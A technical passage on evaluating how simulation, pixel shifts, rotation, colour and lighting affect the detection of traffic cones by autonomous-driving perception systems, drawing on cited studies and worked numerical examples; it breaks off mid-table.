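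A detector may miss a cone in a simulator mainly because of the rendering rather than the perturbation. Leaving out scenes where the detector misses the cone before the change removes the worst cases, but rendering can still lower a cone's score enough that a small perturbation causes a miss. If rendering lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.35, a perturbation that lowers it by another 0.1 pushes it below a threshold of 0.3. In a photograph, the same drop would leave the score at 0.7, and the cone would still be detected.

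Simulated scenes can also be too easy for detectors. Xie, Rößle and colleagues (2026), in *WorkIng*, recorded a German motorway work zone and built simulated ones in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with 14 varieties of cones and cylinders. The camera detector PETR reached an average precision of 56% when trained and tested on simulated data, but 37% when trained and tested on real daytime recordings. The lidar detector CenterPoint reached 97% in simulation and 76% on the real recordings. The simulated and real data contain different mixes of objects, so rendering may not explain the whole gap.

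Detectors trained only on simulated data did poorly on the real daytime recordings, where PETR scored 1% and CenterPoint 13%. Adding simulated scenes to real training data raised PETR's score from 37% to 41%. Xie and colleagues list barriers but not cones among their nine classes, so the effect on cones alone is unknown. *How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025) reports a similar gap between simulation and reality for event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of full images.

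Simulated lidar data has its own artefacts. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026), a study of roadside lidar sensors, compares digital twins of two intersections with the real sites. The simulated scans had about 220,000 points, compared with 50,000 in the real test scans. Simulated objects were smaller and had fewer points, and their bounding boxes were tighter than those drawn by human annotators. One twin was also offset from the real sensor's position. Such differences matter for cones, which may return only a few points at 30 m. An engineer should therefore compare the number of points on simulated and real cones at the same distance, and check that both datasets follow the same rules for drawing boxes.

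### Edited and reconstructed photographs

Pasting a cone into a photograph keeps the real road, light and camera noise. The editor controls which cone appears and where, but has to match its size to its position. If a 0.7 m cone is 35 pixels tall, its size implies a distance of 20 m. If its base is 100 pixels below the horizon, its position implies 15 m. These distances conflict, so no estimate can be correct. Other artefacts include hard edges, missing shadows, light from the wrong side, and a cone that is sharper than its surroundings because it was photographed from closer up. A simple check is to cut out a cone and paste it back in the same place with the same tools, so that any change in the output comes from the editing.

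Changing the camera's pose in a photograph requires depth information. *Object-Scene-Camera Decomposition and Recomposition for Data-Efficient Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2026) describes a method for training data that separates recorded objects from their scenes and recombines them. It then uses a depth map to turn every pixel into a coloured point in space, moves the points, and renders them from the new pose. A single photograph doesn't show surfaces hidden from the original camera, so a large movement leaves gaps that software has to fill.

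Neural re-rendering uses many frames of a recorded drive to reconstruct the scene in 3D, which allows larger camera movements. Image quality falls as the new viewpoint moves away from the recorded ones. *SPVC* (2026), which presents a method for repairing such videos, lists distorted geometry, blur, flicker and mismatches between foreground and background among the usual artefacts. These could easily obscure the outline of a thin cone. Many methods also build the recorded lighting into the reconstruction, according to *DecoupleGS* (2026), so an engineer cannot simply change the sun's position. Re-rendering therefore suits tests of small camera changes better than tests of different times of day.

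Diffusion models can make simulated scenes look more realistic, but they may also change the property being tested. Lim and colleagues explain that their model keeps vehicles in place while generating new colours, textures and lighting. These variations are useful for training, but in the cone experiment they could turn the orange car red.

In *BodyBridge*, Azer and Flohr (2026) measured how well pedestrians' poses survive when CARLA videos are converted into realistic ones. They used a separate network to check whether each person's joints were still where the simulator had put them, and counted a joint as correct if it lay within half a torso length of its true position. For pedestrians closer than 15 m, an existing model guided only by the scene's depth placed 67% of joints correctly. Their model, BodyBridge, which also receives a detailed map of each body, placed 81% correctly. Some of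 the remaining errors come from the checking network.

Azer and Flohr then added about 900 generated frames to the training data of a pedestrian detector. They tested nine versions of these frames, with identical boxes but different pixels. The most faithful version made almost no difference, while less faithful ones lowered AP by 1.0 to 3.9 percentage points. A generator could also change a cone's outline, stripes or contact point, even though a cone has no joints to misplace. Comparing each generated cone with the simulator's exact outline would detect changes of shape, and comparing average colours would detect a repainted car.

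### From simulation to the test track

Physical tests use real sensors and light, so they have no rendering artefacts, but they are slow and offer less control. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) repeated simulated tests on a real track. They needed about eight people for half a day to set up one scenario, and another half day for around 25 runs.

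The team wrote the scenario in Scenic. A car turns right while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. The search varied when the pedestrian started, how far they walked before stopping, and how long they hesitated. A run counted as unsafe if the centres of the car and pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other. Of 1,294 simulations in a digital twin of the track, 2% (about 26) were unsafe.

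The team chose seven cases to test on the track: two that were unsafe in simulation (F1 and F2), three that were safe but close to unsafe cases (M1 to M3), and two that were clearly safe (S1 and S2). A motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road in front of a real car.

| Case | Closest distance in simulation | Closest distances on the track | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
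| F1 | 2.23 m | 2.06 to 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 m | 1.58 to 3.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 m | 7.20 to 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 m | 3.40 to 14.38 m | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 m | 1.94 to 6.36 m | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 m | 2.79 to 8.50 m | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 m | 6.36 to 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

Fremont and colleagues report that simulation and track tests agreed 62.5% of the time for unsafe test cases and 93.3% for safe ones, but these percentages count track runs (5 of 8 and 14 of 15). Counted by case, both unsafe cases produced at least one unsafe run, including a collision in F1, and four of the five safe cases produced none. Simulation was clearly useful for choosing what to test. However, the percentages are a poor guide to how often simulated failures recur in general, because there were only two unsafe cases and the team took both from one cluster, avoiding another group of failures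 that the track equipment could not easily reproduce.

Individual runs matched less well. In M2, the closest distance varied from 3.4 to 14.4 m between runs of the same case, partly because someone had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. When the team fed the timings from four track runs back into the simulator and ran each five times, the results also differed from one another, though less than they differed from the track results.

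The study also contains little evidence about perception. The car ran Apollo 3.5, open-source driving software that detected obstacles with lidar, and the team attributed only one of the six unsafe runs to a detection failure. In that run, the software lost the pedestrian dummy for at least a second and the car hit it. The team attributed four of the other runs to planning and one to a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path.

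A test with cones would be easier to control, because cones stand still and a crew can position them with a tape measure. To repeat the orange-car comparison with a real camera, a team would need a parked test car, three cones, and two cars of the same model in different colours. Swapping the cars several times would keep the sun's movement from biasing the comparison towards one colour.

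## Measuring how position and orientation affect detection

With the 1,000-pixel focal length used earlier, moving a cone 2 cm sideways at a distance of 20 m shifts it by one pixel in the image. The detector's box should also move by one pixel and its confidence score should stay the same, but the score often changes, and sometimes the box disappears. A moving car's view shifts by this much all the time, so engineers test one-pixel shifts as well as larger movements and rotations.

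### Why one pixel can change a detection

One cause is downsampling, the step in which a network shrinks its feature maps. A simple way to halve a map is to keep every second value. Take a row of eight pixels that crosses a bright stripe one pixel wide:

| Position of the stripe | Full row | Values kept |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 |
| One pixel to the right | 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
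| Two pixels to the right | 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 | 0 0 0 1 |

After a two-pixel shift, the kept values are the original ones moved by one place. After a one-pixel shift, the stripe is gone. *Truly shift-equivariant convolutional neural networks with adaptive polyphase upsampling* (2021) gives the general rule:

D₂(T₂ₘ₊₁(x)) = Tₘ(D₂(T₁(x)))

Here D₂ keeps every second value and Tₖ shifts the row by k pixels. Any odd shift therefore gives a moved copy of the result for a one-pixel shift, not of the result for the unshifted row. A network that halves its resolution five times has this problem at each halving. If we ignore the image borders, its coarsest map is only guaranteed to move with the image when the shift is a multiple of 32 pixels.

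This effect is called aliasing, and the standard remedy is to smooth the values before dropping any. If each value becomes half its original value plus a quarter of each neighbour's, the network keeps 0 0 0.5 0 for the original row and 0 0 0.25 0.25 after a one-pixel shift. Smoothing keeps the stripe from disappearing, but the two results still differ.

The output grid can also cause detection problems. Manfredi and Wang (2020), in *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, note that CenterNet, a 2019 detector, predicts objects on a grid four times coarser than the image. If a cone's centre moves from pixel 799 to pixel 800, cell 200 has to detect it instead of cell 199.

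Convolutional networks usually pad the edges of an image with zeros, and their filters can learn to use this padding to work out where an object is in the frame. Position is useful in training because the sky is at the top of most photographs and cones stand on the ground, but using it makes a cone's detection score depend on where the cone appears in the image.

Duplicate removal can turn a small box error into a missed cone. Suppose two cones in a row have boxes of equal height, each 15 pixels wide, with one box 5 pixels to the right of the other. Their overlap (IoU) is 10/20, or 0.50. If one box shifts one pixel towards the other, the overlap rises to 11/19, or 0.58, and non-maximum suppression with a limit of 0.5 deletes one of the boxes.

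### A cone near the threshold

The confidence threshold turns small score changes into misses. Many detectors compute the score from a raw output z:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Suppose that for a distant cone, z is −1 plus 0.4 times the largest value kept from the stripe:

| | Largest value before the shift | Score | Largest value after the shift | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without smoothing | 1 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.27 |
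| With smoothing | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

With a threshold of 0.3, the car stops detecting the cone in both cases, even though smoothing makes the drop in score much smaller. For a closer cone with clearer features, z might be 2 higher. Without smoothing, its score would fall from 0.80 to 0.73, and the car would still detect it. One-pixel tests are therefore most informative for distant or partly hidden cones, whose scores are often close to the threshold.

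*Albireo* (2026), a paper on detecting objects in video, uses the term "detector flicker" for when a visible object's detection score briefly drops below the threshold. The object can go unreported for several frames if the tracking software waits for repeated detections before reporting it again.

### The best and worst one-pixel shifts

Manfredi and Wang measured how much one-pixel shifts can change AP. They tested three detectors on the validation images of COCO, a public dataset of everyday photographs that includes cars and people but has no class for cones. To avoid cutting off any part of a photograph, they placed each one on a slightly larger black background in four positions: unshifted, one pixel across, one pixel down, and both.

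They then looked for the combination of shifts that gave the highest AP50, which is AP when a correct box must have an IoU of at least 0.5. AP ranks the boxes from all images together, so the best shift for one image depends on the shifts chosen for the others. With about 5,000 images and four positions each, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ combinations, too many to try.

Manfredi and Wang used a greedy search instead. It starts with every image unshifted and goes through them one at a time. For each image, it computes the AP50 of the whole dataset with that image in each of the four positions and keeps the best position. One pass takes about 20,000 AP calculations, and further passes changed the result by less than 1%. A second search keeps the worst position each time.

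| Detector | AP50 without shifts | Worst AP50 | Best AP50 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 56.7% | 53.9% | 59.0% | 5.1 points |
| Faster R-CNN | 59.0% | 55.7% | 62.1% | 6.4 points |
| CenterNet | 53.0% | 49.2% | 57.3% | 8.1 points |

The gaps are about as large as the differences between the detectors, but they reflect extremes rather than average losses, because the search uses the correct answers to pick the most harmful or most helpful shift for each image. The unshifted AP50 is almost exactly halfway between the two extremes, so a random one-pixel shift should leave AP50 about the same.

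For example, suppose a detector finds 90 of 100 cones in all four positions, 4 in none, and each of the other 6 in two. Its average recall is 93%, but using each cone's worst position gives 90% and using its best gives 96%. The gap is 6 points, even though shifting the images does not lower recall on average. The more useful result for a car is that detection of 6% of the cones can depend on a one-pixel shift.

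The gap also grows with the number of positions searched. On a sample of 100 images, RetinaNet's gap rose from 6.2 points for shifts of up to one pixel (four positions per image) to 21.5 points for shifts of up to 15 pixels (256 positions). Part of the increase comes from having more chances to find an extreme result.

### Partial remedies

Manfredi and Wang retrained two of the detectors with smoothing before each downsampling step. They also gave CenterNet an output grid with the same resolution as the input image.

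| Change | Detector | AP50 gap before | AP50 gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | RetinaNet | 5.1 points | 3.4 points |
| Smoothing | Faster R-CNN | 6.4 points | 4.6 points |
| Finer output grid | CenterNet | 8.1 points | 7.6 points |

Smoothing reduced the gap between the best and worst AP50 by about 30%. The Faster R-CNN result is more reliable than the RetinaNet result, because the smoothed RetinaNet's printed best and worst AP50, 58.6% and 51.4%, differ by 7.2 points, not the stated 3.4. Smoothing left Faster R-CNN's ordinary AP50 almost unchanged and lowered RetinaNet's by 1.6 points. The finer grid helped CenterNet little, which suggests that grid size was not its main problem.

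Manfredi and Wang tested the influence of position cues by retraining all three detectors on aerial photographs, where objects have no usual place in the frame. The gaps were 4.8 to 5.8 points, somewhat smaller than on COCO, and they concluded that position cues were not a major factor. But the two datasets differ in many other ways. Position cues may also matter more in images from a car's camera, which is fixed in place, so that cones on the road always appear below the horizon.

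Training on shifted images does not fully solve the problem either. CenterNet was the only one of the three trained with random cropping, yet it had the largest gap. *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (2026) explains that such training can make a network less sensitive to small shifts but does not change the parts of its design that cause the sensitivity.

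### Separating box errors from missed objects

AP can also fall when a detector finds the same objects but places its boxes slightly off. Borji (2022) isolated this effect in *Sensitivity of Average Precision to Bounding Box Perturbations* by taking the boxes that the Mask R-CNN detector had predicted on COCO and moving each one pixel in a random direction.

The main COCO score, which averages AP over IoU limits from 0.5 to 0.95, fell by 8.4%. It fell by 23.1% for small objects, those covering less than 32 by 32 pixels, but by only 1.4% for large objects. These are relative changes, so a score of 40% would fall to 36.6%. AP50 fell by 1.5%.

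The overlap of a shifted cone box explains the difference. At 30 m, a 0.7 m cone has a box about 10 pixels wide and 23 tall. Moving the box one pixel across and one down reduces its IoU with the original to

(9 × 22) ÷ (2 × 10 × 23 − 9 × 22) = 0.76

The box still meets an IoU threshold of 0.5 but fails one of 0.8. At 3 m, where the cone appears ten times larger, the same shift gives an IoU of 0.97.

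Manfredi and Wang used AP50, so Borji's result makes it less likely that box errors alone explain their gaps between best and worst cases. But Borji moved boxes at random, while Manfredi and Wang searched for the best and worst cases, which could magnify small box errors. A cone test can settle this with a control, in which the engineer runs the detector once, moves its boxes by one pixel in several directions, and applies the same best-and-worst search to the moved boxes. Only the part of the test's gap that exceeds the control's gap is evidence of changes in what the detector finds.

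### Newer networks

The three detectors in Manfredi and Wang's study date from 2015 to 2019. Many newer vision systems use transformers, which divide the image into square patches and compare the patches with one another. A one-pixel shift changes the contents of every patch.

*Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) measured how shifting an image affects transformers that classify whole images. A small model, XCiT-Nano, classified 70.4% of images correctly, but only 50.9% under the worst shift of up to six pixels in each direction. A random shift changed its answer for 16.3% of images. The larger XCiT-Small fell from 82.0% to 70.9% under the worst shifts. Pixels shifted off one side of the image reappeared on the other, which does not happen with a real camera.

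Michaeli and Soudry then redesigned the network to prevent aliasing throughout. The new version of XCiT-Nano scored 70.5% without shifts and 69.9% under the worst shifts. The redesign increased the training time for XCiT-Small from 69 hours to 487.

Another approach needs less computation. It uses the image content to choose which values to keep when downsampling, so the choice moves with the object. In *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues (2022) trained a network to make this choice and reached 100% consistency in segmentation (labelling every pixel) when the image shifted. Real movements are rarely a whole number of pixels, though. Michaeli and Soudry found that with an earlier version of the method, XCiT-Nano's answer stayed the same under every whole-pixel shift, but under half-pixel shifts it stayed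 the same for only 87.5% of images.

In *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, Ercan (2026) ran recent transformers with the patch grid in four positions and averaged the outputs. On street scenes, the average overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 52.9% to 53.5%, while the running time quadrupled. This small average gain does not show how often the prediction for a single object changes. In a related test, accuracy within 5 pixels of object edges rose by about 1 point. Edges matter for distant cones because much of a cone only 10 pixels wide lies close to an edge.

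In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) tested five object detectors, including the recent YOLO26M, RF-DETR and D-FINE. They cut one object out of each COCO photograph, filled the hole with matching background, and put the object back after moving, shrinking or rotating it. They counted an object as missed if the detector did not find it with a score of at least 0.25.

| Change to the object | Average increase in misses | Range across detectors |
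|---|---|---|
| Moved | 16% | 0% to 41% |
| Rotated | 94% | 62% to 147% |
| Shrunk | 106% | 41% to 168% |

These are relative increases, so 94% means misses nearly doubled. The paper's summary gives an average decrease of 16% for moved objects, but its results for the individual detectors average to a 16% increase. YOLO26M missed almost exactly as many moved objects as unmoved ones, while Faster R-CNN missed 41% more. The moves were much larger than a pixel, since Zlotnikov and colleagues selected photographs with room to shift the object by 40% of the image size. Their results therefore show how position in the scene affects current detectors, but not whether one-pixel shifts still affect them.

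Zlotnikov and colleagues also checked whether detectors gave the missed objects a low score or no box. When they shrank objects, the share with any overlapping box, even one scoring 0.01, fell by 7.7%, while the scores of the remaining boxes fell by only 1.2%. Lowering the score threshold cannot recover a cone that has no box. A cone test should therefore save boxes down to a very low score, not just those that reach the planner.

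### Rotated objects

Researchers have long used rotation to make networks fail. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered 3D models of 30 objects, including 20 vehicles and various street items, against a plain background and tested Inception-v3, a classifier from 2015, on the images. When the poses were completely random, it classified the typical object correctly only 3% of the time. Many of these poses, such as an upside-down bus, are rare on roads.

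In a second test, Alcorn and colleagues tried smaller changes. For each object, they took 100 poses the classifier had recognised and varied one angle or coordinate at a time, trying 100 random values for each. They recorded the smallest change that produced a wrong label. The table gives the medians.

| Change | Smallest change with a wrong label | Share of random values with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
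| Turn about the vertical axis (yaw) | 10.3° | 69% |
| Tilt forwards or backwards (pitch) | 8.0° | 83% |
| Tilt sideways (roll) | 9.2° | 81% |
| Move across the image | 2.0 pixels | 42% |
| Move up or down the image | 4.5 pixels | 49% |

Rotations smaller than these angles are not necessarily safe, because the search tried only 100 random values spread over a full circle and could easily have missed a smaller rotation that also causes an error. It also doesn't follow that most 8° tilts cause errors, because each angle is the smallest that failed among many attempts, and some starting poses were probably already close to failing.

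The study's *Supplementary materials* describe a test of an object detector, YOLOv3. On the 13 objects it recognised best, YOLOv3 was right for 93.8% of ordinary views from different sides but only 24.5% of the poses that had fooled the classifier. It recognised 67% of these poses for an umbrella and 0.3% for a school bus. Unusual poses can therefore fool detectors too, although this test did not measure the smallest rotation needed to fool one.

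Training on unusual poses helped only with familiar objects. After Alcorn and colleagues trained another classifier, AlexNet, on random poses of their 30 objects, its error rate on those objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%. On seven new objects from the same classes, the error rate was still 89.2%. By analogy, a detector trained on fallen cones of one design might still miss a fallen cone of another design.

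### What rotation does to a cone

The yaw figure hardly applies to an upright cone, because turning the cone changes only the view of its base corners and any stickers or dirt. Alcorn and colleagues found that the classifier was far more accurate across poses for ball-shaped objects, which also look similar from many sides.

If a 0.7 m cone 20 m away leans 5° to the side, its tip moves only 6 cm, or 3 pixels. A fallen cone's appearance depends on which way it points. Seen from the side, it is about 35 pixels wide and 15 tall. If it points at the camera, it appears as a disc or a set of rings about 15 pixels across, because a camera 1.5 m above the road views it from only 4° above horizontal.

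Seen from the side, a fallen cone appears rotated by about 90° in the image. Zlotnikov and colleagues found that detection dropped sharply at 45° and 90° and partly recovered at 180°. Their objects did not include cones, but the pattern is a reason to test cones leaning at several angles up to 90°, and then fallen cones pointing in at least eight directions.

Real recordings can supplement these tests if their labels mark fallen cones. *FSOCO* (2020), a dataset of cones from student racing events, has a "knocked over" tag, so engineers can calculate recall for fallen cones separately.

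### Separating shape from size

A detector may miss a fallen cone because its shape is unfamiliar or because it is lower and covers fewer pixels. Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula (2026) faced the same problem in *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation* with construction workers, who look shorter when they kneel or bend. They rendered 200 simulated building sites with people standing, then with the same people in poses taken from real footage. YOLO11s, a small recent detector they had trained further on construction photographs, found a share of people 17 percentage points lower in the second set.

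They then matched the heights in two ways, by shrinking the standing figures and by enlarging the posed ones. For this comparison they used 130 people who were not crowded together or cut off by the image edge.

| Comparison | Loss of recall from the change of posture | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original sizes | 29.2 points | 20.8 to 38.1 |
| Standing figures shrunk | 17.7 points | 10.2 to 25.6 |
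| Posed figures enlarged | 24.6 points | 16.4 to 33.3 |

Height explains part of the loss, but most of it remains in both matched comparisons. The figures in those comparisons still differed in outline and in how much of each person was visible, so the remaining loss is not purely an effect of posture. A second detector, OWLv2, showed a similar pattern across all 968 people, but its results for the smaller group were too uncertain to confirm a difference.

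The design needs one change for cones. A cone that falls sideways swaps its height and width, so its box covers the same area as before. Shrinking an upright cone to the same height would leave it with less than a fifth of that area and put it at an unfair disadvantage. A cone that points at the camera loses both height and area. The test should therefore match height and area separately:

| Cone at 20 m | Width × height | Box area |
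|---|---|---|
| Upright | 15 × 35 pixels | 525 |
| Fallen sideways | 35 × 15 pixels | 525 |
| Upright, shrunk to the height of a fallen cone | 6 × 15 pixels | 90 |
| Fallen, pointing at the camera | 15 × 15 pixels | 225 |
| Upright, shrunk to the area of a cone pointing at the camera | 10 × 23 pixels | 230 |

The engineer should scale the cone model in place, because moving it farther away would also change its background and its position in the image. If the detector finds the small upright cone but misses a cone of equal image area that points at the camera, size alone cannot explain the miss. If it misses both, the cone may be too small to detect.

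The test also needs several cone models. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced their original human figures with new ones, all standing, recall rose by 17 points. It later fell by the same amount when they changed the posture.

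## Measuring how colour, background and lighting affect detection

A cone that stays in the same spot can look quite different at noon, at dusk and in headlights. A test should separately vary the four things that change its appearance: the cone's paint and reflective bands, the background, the lighting, and the camera's settings.

### What sets the colour of a pixel

A colour camera stores a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. Leaving out the finer processing inside the camera, each value is roughly

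pixel value = exposure × white balance × light × reflectance

up to a maximum, usually 255. Reflectance is the share of the light that a surface sends back. Exposure covers the shutter time and the amplification of the signal. White balance is a separate multiplier for each colour, which the camera adjusts to cancel the tint of the light. The table shows an invented cone that reflects 60% of red light, 20% of green and 5% of blue. Hue is the position on the colour wheel, where 0° is red and 60° is yellow.

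| Condition | Red, green, blue | Hue |
|---|---|---|
| Midday sun | 240, 80, 20 | 16° |
| Shade with a quarter of the light | 60, 20, 5 | 16° |
| Low sun with 30% less green and 60% less blue | 240, 56, 8 | 12° |
| Midday sun, exposure doubled | 255, 160, 40 | 33° |

Shade divides the red, green and blue values by the same number, so the hue does not change. The software in *Autonomous Driving System Design for Formula Student Driverless Racecar* (2018) uses this to identify the colours of cones on a student racetrack. It ignores brightness, which greatly reduces the influence of light. This method fails in the last two rows, where the hue itself changes. A low sun tints the cone, and doubling the exposure makes red reach its maximum while green and blue keep rising, so the cone turns yellowish.

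Automatic camera settings also let the background change the cone's pixels. A white van behind the cone can make the camera shorten its exposure, which darkens the cone. Some white-balance methods are based on the assumption that the average colour of a scene is grey, so they can correct for a large orange car as if the light were orange, shifting the whole image towards blue. *Adaptive Low-Light Enhancement for Road Anomaly Detection* (2026), a study of potholes and speed bumps, warns that brightening a dark image afterwards can harm detection through noise, blurred edges and false colours.

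*ROADWork Dataset* (Ghosh, Tamburo and colleagues, 2024) describes 7,416 images from American work zones. The cones in them are usually orange but can be yellow, lime green, blue, red, pink or white, with one or more white or retroreflective collars. Retroreflective material sends light back towards its source, so in headlights these collars shine while the rest of the cone stays dark. A detector may then receive one or two bright strips instead of a cone-shaped outline.

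Contrast with the background can come from brightness, colour or both. Converted to greyscale with the usual weights (0.299 for red, 0.587 for green, 0.114 for blue), the cone in midday sun has a value of 121, and a pale concrete road with a reflectance of 30% has a value of 120. The cone's body is obvious in colour but almost invisible in greyscale, so a greyscale test removes contrast as well as colour, and either loss could cause a miss.

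### How a detector comes to rely on colour

Ordinary training rewards a network for correct bounding boxes, whatever features it uses to produce them. If nearly all the training cones are orange and few other objects are, the network can do well by looking for orange patches of about the right size. It will then tend to miss lime-green cones and mistake other orange objects for cones.

Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested image classifiers on negatives, which keep an object's shape but reverse its brightness. Networks with similar accuracy on the original images differed greatly on the negatives. Good accuracy on ordinary images therefore doesn't show whether a network uses shape. Forcing a network to use shape can reduce its accuracy. In *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), networks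 built around edge detection were less accurate on natural images, though they withstood colour distortion better.

A finer test rotates the hue in steps. *The Shape of Events* (2026) tests nine image models this way at ten hue angles, 36° apart, and records the accuracy at each. Rotating the hue of the whole image would also give the sky and road markings unnatural colours, so the engineer should recolour only the pixels inside the cone's outline.

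Many teams try to reduce this dependence on colour by recolouring images at random during training. Wullrich, Steinke and Goehring (2026), in *Deep Neural Network Based Roadwork Detection for Autonomous Driving*, varied hue, saturation and brightness when they trained YOLO11m, a recent camera detector, for use in Berlin. They did not train a version without these changes, so their results don't show how much the changes helped. Their test images contained only ten cones. Of six models trained on different parts of the data, five found three cones behind a mesh fence and one missed them.

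### A factorial colour test

The follow-up to the Berkeley crash compared an orange car with a silver one behind orange cones. If a system misses the cones in front of the orange car, they may blend into a car of the same colour, or an orange car may disturb the detection of any cone in front of it. To tell these explanations apart, the engineer also has to vary the colour of the cones, using a factorial test in which every cone colour appears with every background colour. The invented results below give the recall for 200 cones, one per scene, with each scene rendered in all six combinations.

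| | Silver car | Orange car | Lime-green car |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Orange cone** | 96% | 78% | 95% |
| **Lime-green cone** | 80% | 79% | 62% |

In front of the silver car, recall is 16 points lower for lime-green cones than for orange ones. This suggests that the detector depends on the familiar colour, although lime green may also stand out less against silver. Replacing the silver car with an orange one costs 18 points for orange cones and 1 point for lime-green ones. The difference between these two effects is the interaction:

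(78 − 96) − (79 − 80) = −17 points

The lime-green car shows the reverse pattern, so in this example the drop in detection comes from matching colours. If the orange car had lowered detection by 18 points in both rows, the interaction would have been zero and the second explanation would fit better. Averaging over the cone colours would hide this pattern by giving the orange car an effect of −9.5 points, which is wrong for both kinds of cone.

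An interaction estimate needs many scenes because it combines the errors of four measurements. If these four came from independent samples of 200 scenes each, the 95% interval for the interaction would be about −27 to −7 points. Using the same scenes in every combination, as here, usually narrows the interval.

The confidence threshold can also make cone colour and car colour appear to interact when they don't. Suppose an orange car lowers the detector's raw output by the same amount for every cone. As with one-pixel shifts, the detector loses only the cones already close to the threshold, so recall falls more for the cone colour with more scores near the threshold. The engineer should therefore compare raw outputs as well as recall. Locking the exposure and white balance also helps, as does adding a grey car as bright as the orange one, since paints differ in brightness as well as hue.

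### A factorial test on real cars

Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, ran a physical test of this type at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body. Three production cars drove at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy on a crosswalk at night. The team combined four outfits, three levels of street lighting and two crossing directions, with up to three runs per combination. These are the average speed reductions for the Mazda CX-5 with low beams:

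| Outfit | No street lighting | 10 lux | 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 30% | 31% | 84% |
| Reflective jacket | 53% | 58% | 62% |
| Black with reflective strips on limbs and joints | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Street lighting of 20 lux added 54 points for black clothing but only 9 for the jacket. The strips make people easier for human drivers to recognise, but they stopped the Mazda from braking at all. The Honda CR-V did not brake for a dummy wearing the strips or the jacket under any lighting. The Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in 52 of its 53 runs, so the problem isn't inherent to the task.

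Kidd and Spivey suggest that the strips may have broken the human form into segments. Bright collars on a dark cone could have the same effect, but a test with three cars and a dummy is not enough evidence to assume so. The test also measured braking, which depends on more than detection, and two of the cars also had radar. AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving* reports similar results from tests by AAA, the American motoring organisation. The effect of high-visibility clothing ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, although the share of night-time collisions avoided rose from zero in 2019 to 60% in 2025.

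### Unfamiliar cones on the racetrack and in new cities

The most direct evidence on changes to a cone's surface comes from driverless student racing, where blue cones mark the left edge of the track and yellow cones the right. AMZ Driverless, a team from ETH Zurich, found cones by their shape in the lidar data, then identified their colour from lidar intensity (the strength of the returning pulse) without using camera colour. Going up the cone, the intensity changes from high to low to high on yellow cones, which have a black band, and from low to high to low on blue cones, which have a white one.

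Gosala, Bühler and colleagues (2018), in *Redundant Perception and State Estimation for Reliable Autonomous Racing*, compared two ways of reading this pattern: a fixed rule that checked whether the intensity first rose or first fell, and a small neural network. Both correctly classified about 96% of nearby cones of the familiar type. At the German competition, the cones carried an extra sticker that changed their intensities. The rule misclassified many of them, while the network was "hardly affected". Kabzan, Valls and colleagues (2019), in *AMZ Driverless*, report the same comparison and limit colour recognition to 4.5 m because cones farther away return too few points.

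So a sticker can cause errors in a lidar system as well as a camera, and a learned classifier can tolerate a change that makes a simple rule fail. But the test covers only one kind of sticker at very short range, and misjudging a cone's colour is a different error from failing to detect the cone.

ROADWork provides a rougher measure from public roads. It compares a detector trained with labelled images from one city and unlabelled images from the others with a detector trained with labels from every city. The first detector's AP50 was 5.4 points lower for cones, 12.6 points lower for drums and 20.7 points lower for vertical panels. Cone detection transferred better than detection of most other work-zone objects, perhaps because cones look more alike from city to city. The comparison does not separate the effect of cone design from the effects of streets, cameras and light. Nearly all the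 images show daytime and good weather, so ROADWork has no useful result for cones at night.

### Detectors in darkness and bad weather

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five camera detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images and tested them in other conditions. The classes were cars, buses, trucks and people, but not cones. The table gives the relative loss of AP50, from the least to the most affected detector.

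| Condition | Loss averaged over four classes | Loss for cars |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0% to 3% | 0% to 11% |
| Snow | 16% to 24% | 0% to 0.5% |
| Rain | 19% to 35% | 6% to 15% |
| Night | 50% to 63% | 22% to 34% |

The figures for cars are more reliable than those for buses and trucks, because the night images contained 2,000 cars but only 57 buses and 22 trucks. Each class still counts equally in the average. Detection of people, the smallest objects in the test, fell by 35% to 49% at night. For YOLO11m, precision on people barely changed (75% by day, 74% at night), but recall fell from 55% to 36%, so the decline came from missed people, not false alarms.

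The clear images came from one dataset (BDD100K) and the rest from another (ACDC), so they differed in more than lighting. The smallest detector, YOLOv8n, scored 54% on buses in clear weather and 66% in fog. Since fog does not make buses easier to see, the 23 buses in the foggy images must have been easier to detect for some other reason, such as their size or distance.

The WorkIng dataset by Xie and colleagues keeps more things constant by recording the same work zone by day and by night with the same sensors. Barriers are the nearest substitute for cones, which have no class of their own there:

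| Detector | Sensors | Barrier AP, day | Barrier AP, night |
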